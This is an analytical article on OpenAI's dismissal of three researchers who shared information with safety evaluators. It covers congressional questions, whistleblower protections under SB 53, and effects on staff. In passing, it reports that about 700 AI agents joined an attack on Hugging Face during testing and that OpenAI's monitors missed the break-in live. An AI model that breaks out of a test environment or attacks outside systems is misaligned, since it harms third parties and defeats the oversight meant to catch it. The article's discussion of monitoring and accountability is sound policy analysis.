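On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

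Casar and his colleagues called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but neither side has described them quite that way. OpenAI says they broke rules on information, and Korbak says he was doing work the company had assigned him. Someone who talks to an evaluator at their employer's request is not a whistleblower, even if the conversation reveals something awkward.

The letter also describes something closer to whistleblowing. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, it did not mention these warnings. Neither employee was necessarily among the three whom OpenAI later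 dismissed.

If the account is right, the two employees used the internal route as OpenAI recommends, and their warning failed. OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, the company said that in a replay of the incident, its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than live detection because the engineers already know that an attack took place. Still, the result suggests that the better monitoring the employees wanted might have given OpenAI time to stop the agents.

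### Which protections could apply

Whistleblower law probably does not protect staff merely for talking to METR or Redwood, because neither California's SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's federal bill covers reports to evaluators.

The distinction has some justification, because officials have legal powers to investigate and public duties to keep secrets, while an evaluator's powers and duties come from its agreement with the company. But METR had already obtained the records and understood them.

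The three could have a stronger claim if they had also warned someone inside the company. Their jobs plausibly made them covered employees under SB 53, which protects staff responsible for managing the risk of the worst incidents. They would also need to identify a protected report, such as a warning to a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or about a breach of the company's published safety framework. Their letter does not describe one. It says that Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and executives, but a court might find a conversation about a worrying industry trend too general.

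Suppose a researcher tells a manager in June that the monitors would miss an agent escaping from a test, and the company dismisses the researcher in October for using disappearing messages. If the June warning qualifies for legal protection and the researcher shows that it contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Its case would be stronger if it had also dismissed people who used such messages but had raised no concerns, and weaker if half the office used them and it had punished only the researcher.

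A company with thousands of employees will sometimes dismiss critics for reasons unconnected with their criticism. OpenAI cited misconduct when it fired Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and the three researchers, and the pattern fits two explanations. The company may look for violations by people who have become inconvenient, or people who feel strongly about safety may be more willing to bend rules on information. Only a comparison with how OpenAI treated similar violations by other staff could distinguish between these explanations, which also makes it the best way to judge the company's denial. OpenAI has the figures needed for that comparison.

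Without a protected report, the three would probably have only an uncertain common-law claim. They could have no legal remedy even if they are right that they acted in good faith.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Unlike the three OpenAI researchers, Jacob Coxon resigned before warning the public, leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's widely read letter led three senators who usually disagreed about AI to support the same legislation, while the OpenAI researchers received a letter from 20 House members of one party.

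The cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. Coxon had left a different company and was warning the public about AI, while the OpenAI researchers were mainly explaining a dispute with their employer. A warning about a danger to everyone is likely to attract more readers than an argument about information policies, and the public may have been paying closer attention after Coxon's letter. Support from three senators is also far from enough to pass a law.

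Someone who has resigned can address the whole country at once without risking dismissal. But the public could not have learned from a resignation letter that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, or why they did it. METR learned this from transcripts that OpenAI gave it and from conversations with OpenAI's staff. That work depended on current employees, who could still lose their jobs.

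### Evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff

A chilling effect is hard to observe because it consists of what people decide not to say. Daniel Kokotajlo complained of one at OpenAI in 2024, when describing pressure on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks. In 2026, the fear was that ordinary work with outsiders could end a career.

The main evidence comes from the three researchers, who wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They added that if conduct "considered normal last month" could now lead to dismissal, everyone had to guess what was allowed. On X, Wang told those who remained that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why".

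The three presumably know what their friends at the company are saying. But they have an interest in presenting their dismissal as a danger to everyone, and they did not name any colleagues who had changed their behaviour or say how many had. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be much better evidence. OpenAI sent employees a memo about the case, so employees may know more than the public about the grounds for the dismissal.

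Other evidence shows that OpenAI tolerates a good deal of open disagreement. In February 2026 an OpenAI engineer wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about being able to slow AI development. In all, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. In June 2024 the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter all withheld their names.

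The growth from four signatures to 394 is a real change, but the two documents asked for different things. The Right to Warn letter asked companies to give up some of their power over critics, while the petition asked for the option to buy time if AI development moved too fast, which the companies were willing to endorse. Signing something one's employer endorses takes less courage and doesn't require disclosing any internal information.

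The dismissals may therefore have little effect on opinions and resignation essays. They are more likely to reduce the informal help that an evaluator gets from people inside the company, such as quick replies, hints that a file is missing, and candid accounts of what went wrong. Staff can withdraw that help without breaking any commitment to outside auditors by sending each question to the legal team. METR would probably be the first to notice if they did.
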